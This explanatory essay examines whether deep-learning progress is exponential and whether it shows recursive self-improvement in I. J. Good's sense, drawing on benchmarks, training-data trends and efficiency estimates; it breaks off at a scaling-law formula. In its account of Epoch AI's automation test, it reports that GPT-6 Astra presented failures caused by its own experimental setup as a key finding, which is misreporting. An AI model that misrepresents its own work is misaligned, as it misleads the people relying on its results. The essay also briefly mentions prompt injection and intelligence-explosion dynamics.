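# Is Progress in Deep Learning Exponential, and Does It Show Recursive Self-Improvement?

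## Good's argument and what "exponential" means

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, argued from the late 1950s that this process would produce an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, accelerating rise in machine ability that would leave people far behind. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Researchers disagree about whether its progress resembles the process Good described. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and much of it is about what "exponential" means and what to measure.

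### Good's argument

Good gave an early version of his argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined that people would design one machine that was good enough, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and use it to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near some critical size. If so, people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

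The version people quote came later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into two sentences, which come apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
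4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is also fairly safe, at least if people built the ultraintelligent machine, because a designer better than any person should be able to improve on the best machine people have designed, which is itself. Nearly all the problems are in the inference from there to the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion requires the design step to happen repeatedly, and Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies this repetition. Good also doesn't specify how long each round takes, how large each improvement is, or whether improvements get harder to find.

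Three examples show how much these omissions matter. In each, every machine designs a better successor, as Good's third step requires, but only the first example looks at all like an explosion. If each successor is 50% better than the last and takes a year to build, ability grows exponentially. If the first successor is 50% better, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, ability levels off at about 2.4 times its starting value. If each successor is 50% better but takes twice as long to build as the one before, and the first takes a year, then ten generations take 1,023 years and yield a machine about 58 times as able as the original.

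Good's views about the difficulty of the steps were guesses. In 1965 Good thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could have an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), Good judged it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. A note in that essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever happened before in any science, which describes the speed of progress but not the shape of the curve.

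Good was wrong about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. These errors count against him as a forecaster of dates, but they have little bearing on his inference about what happens after such a machine exists.

### How neural networks learn

Good's guess about the machinery has held up better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

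A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the word "dog"). Training begins with more or less random weights. The training program feeds in some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. Examples to which people have attached the right answers are called labelled data.

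Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Developers can increase it by spending more money and using better chips. They can also find methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called improving algorithmic efficiency.

Developers of language models start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Nobody needs to label the documents, because the next piece of text is the answer. The network's average error on text it has not seen is called its pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a person's judgement or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.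 Ord says that much recent progress has relied on automatic checks, and that performance may level off in fields without them.

### The sceptical reply

The sceptical reply to Good, as applied to deep learning, took shape mostly before 2018. It runs together three claims:

- Progress in deep learning is not exponential.
- Its advances are narrow, and most of them rest on data labelled by people.
- It contains no loop of the kind Good described, in which machines design better machines.

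Writers of the time usually made only one or two of these claims. In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet concluded that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and diminishing returns and "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". Crivello quotes this passage and partly disputes it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. The blogger srconstantin (2017) surveyed results in games, image recognition, speech and language in *performance trends in ai*, and found that narrow AI had improved on many kinds of problem but no evidence that the algorithms were headed for general AI in the near future. Performance in games did improve exponentially, which srconstantin attributed ("you get out what you put in") to exponential growth in data and computing power.

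That finding shows that progress can be exponential without a loop. The game-playing program AlphaZero did have a small loop. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, so no person had to label positions for it. Each improved version played better games, which were used to train the next version. Yet it stayed narrow, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites it as an example of repeated self-training that reaches a plateau. A sceptic could therefore be right about narrowness but wrong about labelled data, or right that progress is not exponential but wrong that there is no loop, so each claim needs its own evidence.

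In Good's loop, machines that surpass people at all intellectual work design their successors without needing human researchers. This differs from a partial feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research that people still direct. Good foresaw something close to the partial loop. He wrote in 1965 that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and machines working in very close, "symbiotic" partnership would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats.

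Current authors define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord applies the term to everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops with people in them are "arguably already at play", and give as examples automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires the gains from one cycle to add to the capacity for the next, so more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Someone who announces in 2026 that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be right in Ord's sense even if Good's loop has not begun. The stricter standard seems more useful for testing the sceptics' claims, because almost any helpful software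 would meet the looser one.

### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays fixed. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later levels off. In the table below, every quantity starts at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles each year. The super-exponential one doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. The sigmoid almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100.

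| Growth | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 5,040 | 362,880 | 39,916,800 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

After three years the exponential and the sigmoid differ by about 6%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI ability, so a few years of steady doubling don't rule out a later ceiling. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example from demography in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026. Growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

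Exponential growth can also be slow. In an example from a January 2018 blog post by CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially but does not make anyone rich quickly. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in machine intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years.

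Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. A quantity that doubles every $m$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/m}$ in a year. Doubling every 18 months, the traditional pace of computing power, comes to about 1.6 times a year. Doubling every seven months comes to $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every 129 days comes to $2^{365/129}$, or about 7 times. Over three years, a quantity grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 360-fold if it doubles every 129 days.

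### Exponential growth without a loop, and a loop without exponential growth

Rising investment and better chips can drive exponential growth without any AI system taking part in the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Growth of this kind would stop if investors stopped funding it.

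Recursive self-improvement can be slow. The post from Princeton CITP used computer chess to dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines designing better machines. From the 1980s on, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) rose almost linearly. If designing machines is similar, exponential increases in the designer's intelligence bring only linear increases in its design skill. Every machine could then design a better one without causing an explosion, because intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time $T$, it would have grown roughly like $T \log T$, which is barely faster than linear growth.

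The post calls it very plausible, though not certain, that machine design works this way, and puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. Its logical point holds, since Good's premises do not exclude the slow case. The argument is weaker as evidence about AI research, because it relies on an analogy with one game and on one way of scoring that game.

A steady exponential trend is therefore not enough to tell whether a loop exists. Outside money alone could produce such a trend, and so could AI that contributes more every year while the remaining problems get harder at a matching pace. Acceleration is more informative, though investors can cause that too by increasing their spending faster than before.

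### The choice of yardstick

Chess progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds of winning. An Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of those odds, which are the more basic quantity. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains a steady 50 points a year increases its odds by about a third each year. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential. Whether the Princeton argument holds depends on which of the two quantities determines how much better the next machine will be, which we cannot learn from chess ratings.

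Percentage scores cause a different problem, because they stop at 100. Imagine a system whose error rate halves every year:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Tasks per error | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Three charts of the same system's progress can have different shapes. Accuracy rises more slowly each year, with gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The number of tasks per error doubles every year. The logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line.

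This misled at least one careful observer. srconstantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction to the top of the post explaining that gains in the raw score have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. On a logarithmic scale of errors, results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. A follow-up, *more on progress in image recognition* (srconstantin, 2017), plotted six other image benchmarks in the same way and found upward trends on all of them, with the possible exception of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best error rate on MNIST fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but took about another fifteen to reach 0.21%. So some plateaus are real and can't be explained by the choice of scale.

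The length of the tasks a model can complete has no maximum, so unlike accuracy, it can keep growing exponentially as long as there are longer tasks. This is one reason researchers now often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ord compares it to mean time between failures, an engineering measure that goes to infinity when a machine stops failing. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having new ideas.

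The most relevant measure for Good's argument is how quickly AI systems can produce the next real improvement in AI. Accuracy at recognizing photographs has almost no bearing on this. The length of the tasks a model can complete has some, but a model that can work alone for a day may still be carrying out a person's idea.

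## Whether deep learning is narrow and dependent on labelled data

In 2016, image classifiers supported the claims that deep learning was narrow and that it depended on labelled data. Researchers collected photographs, paid people to label them, and trained a network to give the same labels. The network could name the objects in a new photograph but do nothing else. Ten years later, the claim about labelled data is mostly false, although developers pay experts a great deal for a different kind of help. The claim about narrowness is false in the sense the sceptics meant, but the leading models are still much better at some kinds of work than at others.

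### The evidence in 2016 and 2017

The photographs often came from ImageNet. Its creators sorted pictures into categories of object, with about 600 pictures per category on average, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to help with the labelling, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A yearly competition used part of the collection from 2010 to 2017. The organisers published the training pictures with their labels, but withheld the labels of a separate test set, which they used to compare the entrants' programs. Even with a crowd of workers, it was infeasible to mark where every object was in more than a million pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

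Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a deep network. Other developers then often took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a smaller set of their own pictures. So what a classifier had learned carried over to other tasks, but those tasks were also visual, and each usually needed new labels.

Andrew Ng, the founding lead of the Google Brain research team and then at Baidu, told business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) that almost all recent progress was of one type. Software takes an input A, such as a photograph, and quickly produces a simple response B, such as whether there are people in it. Its "Achilles' heel" was its need for many examples of A and B together. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech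 recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. Ng thought that a good team could copy another team's software within a year or two but would have great trouble getting hold of that team's data.

Ng also offered the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. This would include checking a security video for suspicious behaviour but not proving a theorem. He thought there might well be a breakthrough to higher levels of intelligence, but saw no clear path to one.

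Game programs didn't need labelled pictures, but they were at least as narrow. DeepMind's Atari program learned dozens of arcade games from the screen and the score, but its developers had to train a new network for each game. DeepMind's AlphaGo played only Go. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, described the progress of those years as progress toward "general approaches for building narrow systems".

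Even within one game, the skill could look shallow. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The Atari program found the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. But it moved the paddle in jerks, and didn't place it where the ball would land according to the law of reflection.

### What the 2017 charts showed about computing power

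A 2017 blog survey of performance trends charted results over time and, where there were data, against computing power. Deep learning had almost nothing to do with the steady rise in chess ratings, which had one jump, in 2008, that coincided with better hardware. Giraffe, a deep-learning chess program from 2015, was rated only 2,412, about the level of the best programs in the late 1990s. In Go, AlphaGo's Elo rating grew linearly, or slightly less, with exponential growth in hardware.

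Deep learning brought sudden jumps in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012, but no clear jump in language tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions or spotting paraphrases, where older methods were doing about as well. The blogger guessed that deep learning might suit images and sounds better than symbols. This guess has held up worse than anything else in the survey, because it was through language that deep learning stopped being narrow.

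The roughly straight line for ImageNet on a logarithmic scale of errors means that, apart from the jump, the error rate shrank by about the same fraction every year. Computing power was growing by roughly the same factor every year. The two trends together imply a power law:

$$E = k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the error rate, $C$ is computing power, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Similarly, if an Elo rating rises by the same number of points with each doubling of computing power, the odds of winning grow as a power of $C$.

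Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, so that quadrupling the computing power halves the error rate. A system with a 20% error rate then needs 4 times the computing power to reach 10%, 16 times to reach 5%, and 64 times to reach 2.5%.

The blogger concluded that returns to computing power had been more or less constant, and that scaling up the same methods should keep improving narrow systems for at least a while. These returns are constant only for each doubling of computing power, so the return on each additional chip falls quickly. In the example, the first halving of the error rate takes 3 extra units of computing power and the third takes 48. The image charts also had time on the horizontal axis, so some of the improvement presumably came from better methods rather than hardware.

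Another prediction was that the curve would not bend upward, because adding chips does not make deep learning algorithms smarter per chip. That is right for a fixed algorithm, but researchers keep changing the algorithms, and in Good's loop the machines would make the changes. The charts therefore couldn't show whether such a loop was possible, because they recorded results from methods that people designed and hardware that people paid for.

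### Where the training signal comes from now

A worker who labels a photograph supplies the right answer for one example. Developers now rely on four other sources of answers or scores, and people do different work for each.

With self-play, the rules of a game supply the answers. AlphaZero learned without the records of human games that AlphaGo had started with. At each position, its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search program used those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. When the game ended, its result became the right answer for who would win from each position, and the moves the search had favoured became the right answers for which moves were promising. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of this, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

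People supplied the rules of the game, a program that could play it very fast, and an unambiguous definition of winning. Few jobs outside games come with all three. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of inflated claims about AI. The cars also learned by practice, but this took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of practice can happen.

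In pretraining, a model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it, so every word serves as a label. A trillion words therefore provide about a million times as many labels as a million labelled photographs. Ng's description of the software still fits, with A as the text so far and B as the next piece of it, but nobody has to pay for the labels any more.

This change in the training signal also explains much of the change in breadth. A network trained to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, a legal contract or a proof does better if it learns some chemistry, law and mathematics, none of which would help a network trained only to tell cats from dogs. People still supply all the original text, although they wrote most of it for other purposes, and developers decide which documents to include.

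A network that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because exam papers do. Developers deal with this partly through human preference ratings. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, $r$, so that the probability that a rater prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ is

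$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_x - r_y)}}$$

This is the formula behind Elo ratings, apart from the units, with answers in place of chess players. The second network can then score far more answers than any group of raters could read, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. People supply the comparisons and the instructions for making them. Comparing answers takes less effort than writing a good one, but a comparison is only useful if the rater can tell which answer is better, and that gets harder as the work requires more expertise.

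The fourth source is a program that checks answers, for example by comparing a number with a known solution. It can score thousands of the model's attempts at one problem, whereas one label on a photograph gives one right answer. But a pass or fail alone carries little information, and it doesn't show which step of a long attempt went wrong.

People don't have to write all the problems either. In mathematics and coding, checking an answer is easier than finding it, so, as Transformer explains, AI can produce many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and use those to train later models. Large developers also routinely use the output of their biggest models to train smaller and cheaper ones. In both cases AI produces training data for AI, a small, partial feedback loop of the kind the sceptics of 2017 saw only in games. People still choose the subjects and build the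 checkers, and the method doesn't transfer easily to work that a program can't check.

### What developers buy from people in 2026

For that kind of work, developers buy graded environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools, an assignment and a way of scoring what the model does. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years, according to Transformer. They also spend tens of billions on computing power, and some people guess that about a fifth of the computing budget goes to generating data in-house.

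Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows what goes into such environments. Surge AI, which sells training data and the services of human experts, built the set to test AI on professional tax work, but a training environment needs much the same parts. The set has 50 cases and 1,789 files, about 36 per case, with conflicting records and incomplete instructions. In one case, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as opening files) correctly worked out that both dates met this requirement, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale was delayed.

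That agent would have passed a simple check of its final answer. Marking it down requires someone who knows that a good tax adviser would have brought up the deadline. The expert now contributes a realistic case and a list of what a competent professional would notice, rather than a label such as "dog", and a limited number of people can write one. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is a heavy bottleneck. His company builds environments for several leading AI companies, including environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The tasks have to come from red teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

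McIntyre sells environments, so he has a commercial reason to stress how hard they are to make. But the amount companies spend supports his claim, since they would hardly pay billions a year for human input that they could generate themselves.

The sceptics' literal claim was true in 2016 but is false now. Almost all the recent progress that Ng described relied on labelled data, which is only a small part of what the leading models learn from today. A weaker version of the claim is still true, because developers need people to say what good work looks like wherever no automatic check exists. People therefore remain part of the process, and today's feedback loop is at most partial. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of this human-provided data would slow an intelligence explosion by months or by years.

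### One model, many kinds of work

The most striking evidence against narrowness comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In 2017 it was normal for a program to do one thing well, whereas this model made progress on hundreds of different research problems without a new network for each.

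Mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Work does remain after a proof arrives, such as understanding it and connecting it to other results. But this doesn't make the model narrow in the old sense, and none of these problems would have passed Ng's one-second test.

In November, an OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. The proof has a computer-checked version and a written version of 1,147 pages, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). The same month, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford,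 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also designed proteins, which extends the evidence beyond mathematics. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that a laboratory made and tested 322 of them, and 35, or about 11%, attached to their targets. If mathematics were the only example, a sceptic could object with some force that checkers work unusually well in that field and that outsiders can't find out what else an unreleased model can do. But no program can settle whether a protein binds by inspecting its design, so this success is harder to attribute to automatic checking.

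General models have also become good at games, which used to be the domain of narrow AI. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The game came out nearly a decade ago, so the models' training data probably included a lot about it. The researchers therefore also tested the top models on the sequel, released in 2026, and they did reasonably well.

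Leading human players are still better at both games, whereas AlphaZero was better than every human at the three games it played. But AlphaZero could do nothing else, while the model that wins at Slay the Spire also writes software and fills in tax forms.

### Uneven abilities

The table below shows the results of one model, GPT-6 Astra, on different tests. The first four rows come from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others from Epoch AI. The percentages are not on a common scale, so 98% in one row and 72.6% in another don't by themselves show that the model is better at the first task.

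| Test | Kind of task | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 98% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzles with unstated rules | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 100% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | Long strategy game | 98% of runs won | Mantell and Stewart |
| Slay the Spire, hardest difficulty | Same game | 17% of runs won | Mantell and Stewart |
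| Slay the Spire 2, hardest difficulty | Newer, less familiar game | 35% of runs won | Mantell and Stewart |

Epoch estimates that, at the hardest difficulty, top human players win about 85% of runs in the original game and 95% in the sequel. A model that gets a nearly perfect score on a test of research mathematics is therefore far behind top players of a card game.

Models from different companies are uneven in different ways. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering when it announced the model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it set a record of 170 on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests. On the matching index for software, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The weakness seems to have persisted in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional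 tasks in eleven fields, but was bad at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

All models score lower on long professional assignments. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on the GDPx benchmark when it launched in early November. GDPx was designed to be hard for the best models, so the low score partly reflects the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses tasks from real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is a sixfold rise, though some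 of it may come from better software around the models, and the professional still did better on more than five projects in six.

Models also had trouble learning from their own experience, at least in the summer of 2026. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported results from EBR-bench, in which AI struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. AlphaZero improved with every batch of games, but it did so during training, while its weights were changing. The weights of a model in ordinary use stay fixed, so it can only draw on notes and what is in its context window.

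Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, has called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. The phrase is fair if "jagged" gets as much weight as "AGI". Some of the jaggedness comes from how the models learn, since they are strong where a program can mark the work and weaker where only an expert can. But this can't be the whole explanation, because programs can mark software too, and GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at software.

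### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do the jobs of its own staff. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

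Epoch's staff marked the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the items it satisfied may have been the easy ones. If a person had submitted the results, Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision.

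The failures were mostly due to poor judgement. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still put so much information into a graphic that readers would have struggled to follow it. Both models did better on coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clearer.

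A second test in November again used six models and real Epoch tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees.

The test comes from a single organisation with strong views about how its charts should look. Unlike a new employee, the models in the October round got no comments on a first draft, but one attempt without help is a reasonable condition for testing whether a model can replace a worker. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task before publishing the October results, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and has since partly automated that work. If Epoch removes tasks whenever a model masters them, "none met our standard" will stay true for longer than it would with a fixed list.

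Even so, the test is good evidence that the leading models can't yet take over a varied research job. It doesn't support the older claim that deep learning is narrow, because a system that was narrow in the 2017 sense could not have attempted most of these tasks, let alone met most of the items on a marking list.

### Whether a narrow system could start a loop

Even if the sceptics had been right that deep learning is narrow, that wouldn't rule out a self-improvement loop. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. A system that was bad at tax advice and card games could start a loop if it was good enough at AI research to produce a successor that was better at it. Breadth isn't sufficient either, because a model could do a thousand different jobs without contributing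 anything to the next model.

Even AI research alone involves many kinds of work. According to Transformer, it includes writing clean code, designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running enormous computing clusters. Some of these tasks suit current models well because a program can check the result. Others require deciding which experiment is worth running and what its results mean, and these are close to the tasks that the models did worst on at Epoch. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves, proposes a new way to track how much of this work AI has taken over. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no. So the gaps that matter for Good's argument are those within AI research, and for now people fill them.

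## Evidence from inputs and training loss

Deep learning's inputs have grown exponentially for more than a decade. Pretraining loss, the error that developers use those inputs to reduce, has mostly fallen slowly. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. One possible cause is a loop in which AI improves AI. Other possible causes are more ordinary, such as OpenAI applying a backlog of human research all at once.

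### Compute, spending and efficiency

Compute in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year, mostly because of higher spending, but the largest runs don't always produce the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress. Even so, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which algorithms work.

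Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains differ by about a factor of two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated about six times a year, which means the compute needed halves in less than five months.

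These differences compound, so over three years a threefold yearly gain becomes 27-fold and a sixfold yearly gain becomes 216-fold. The agreement among the three lower figures is weaker support than it looks, because Amodei's is a guess and Gundlach and colleagues inferred theirs from prices. They looked only at open models, to keep competition between sellers from distorting the result, and divided out the falling price of hardware.

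### Measuring an efficiency gain

Researchers measure gains in efficiency by comparing how much compute developers needed to reach the same level of performance in different years. If the best method of 2024 needed eight units of compute and the best method of 2026 needs one, efficiency has risen eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so if training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

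The calculation requires knowing how much compute each developer used, which the leading companies rarely publish. If outsiders overestimate this compute, as Kaplan says they usually have for Claude, they credit hardware with gains that came from better methods. They will underestimate efficiency growth if they overestimate the compute used for recent models by more than that used for older ones.

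A harder problem is that some methods save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones. For example, a new method might need $C$ units of compute to reach a result for which the old method needs $C^{1.2}$.

| Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1,000 | about 4,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 16 million | 16 times |
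| 1,000,000,000 | about 63 billion | 63 times |

A university group that tests this method with a thousand units will report a fourfold gain, while a company that trains with a billion units will get a 63-fold gain. If the company had raised its budget from a million units to a billion after adopting the method, its measured gain would have grown fourfold with no new invention. So part of what researchers record as better algorithms may be a by-product of spending, and that part would stop growing if budgets stopped growing. Such methods are also an obstacle to an intelligence explosion that relies on small experiments, because researchers would underestimate the methods' benefits at that scale.

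The sixfold-a-year figure is therefore an average over the model sizes people happened to train. It is enough to show that efficiency has grown at a rate comparable to compute, but not to estimate how much faster AI would improve if researchers had the ideas without additional hardware.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described how a language model's loss falls as its developer adds compute. A common form of the relation is

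$$L(C) = L_{min} + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^a$$

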